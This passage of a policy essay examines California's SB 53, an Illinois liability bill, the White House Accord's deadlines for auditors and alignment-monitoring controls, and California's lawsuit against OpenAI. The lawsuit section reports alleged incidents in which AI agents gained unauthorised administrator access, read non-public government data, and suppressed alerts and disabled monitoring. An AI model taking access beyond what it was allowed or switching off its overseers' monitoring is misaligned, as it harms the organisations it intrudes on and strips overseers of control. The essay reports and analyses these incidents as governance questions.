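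It is harder to show that the law has weakened the promises themselves. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change seven months before California passed the law. Google DeepMind tightened parts of its framework in April 2026, when the law was already in force. A better test would score each company's texts from before and after January 2026 on the same criteria and check whether firm wording had become rarer in the documents the law covers.

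Legislators could also reward companies for publishing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would give companies a strong reason to have a framework but little reason to write a demanding one, because the bill's summary ties the protection to publication rather than to the quality of the safeguards.

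### The White House Accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments and has opposed state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a national law that would override state laws it considers burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove the duty to comply with a framework without California's consent.

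The White House Accord, which companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary scheme that the government arranged, like the White House commitments of 2023. The new agreement has firmer dates. Officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that the White House announced:

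- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

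If the companies meet these dates, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31, which is an improvement on the vaguest of the 2023 commitments. It will be harder to tell what the auditor can see, whether it can publish its findings, and whether "minimum internal standards" means one shared standard or a different one at each company.

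The White House announced the December deadline only four weeks ahead, whereas OpenAI took about nine weeks to turn Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators into signed agreements. A company short of time could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor with a narrow task. Reuters mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. But all six companies have reasons to stay on good terms with a government that buys their products and regulates their exports, so they may be more likely to keep to the Accord than to a promise made only to the public.

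### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI is the most prominent attempt by a state to hold a frontier developer to account for its safety practices. It relies on older laws that apply to any business. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

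The complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical parts of the company's systems, and that its models read non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The 80 incidents that the attorney general has publicised are cases of lost control during testing that OpenAI itself reported to the state, not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

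The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter far more. SB 53 provides only fines when a company breaks its framework, which may be one reason the state turned to other laws.

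The Los Angeles Times, CBS News, the Associated Press and IBTimes UK mention neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework in their accounts of the case. The complaint could still refer to either, and a breach of SB 53 might help to show that OpenAI acted unlawfully.

If the state won a case over misleading statements, that would affect voluntary frameworks too. A company that described strict controls in a policy paper or blog post could face a deception claim if its practice fell short, even if the promise wasn't in the document it wrote to comply with SB 53. Putting ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document would then be legally riskier than Anthropic and OpenAI may have assumed, and their lawyers would have another reason to cut those promises.
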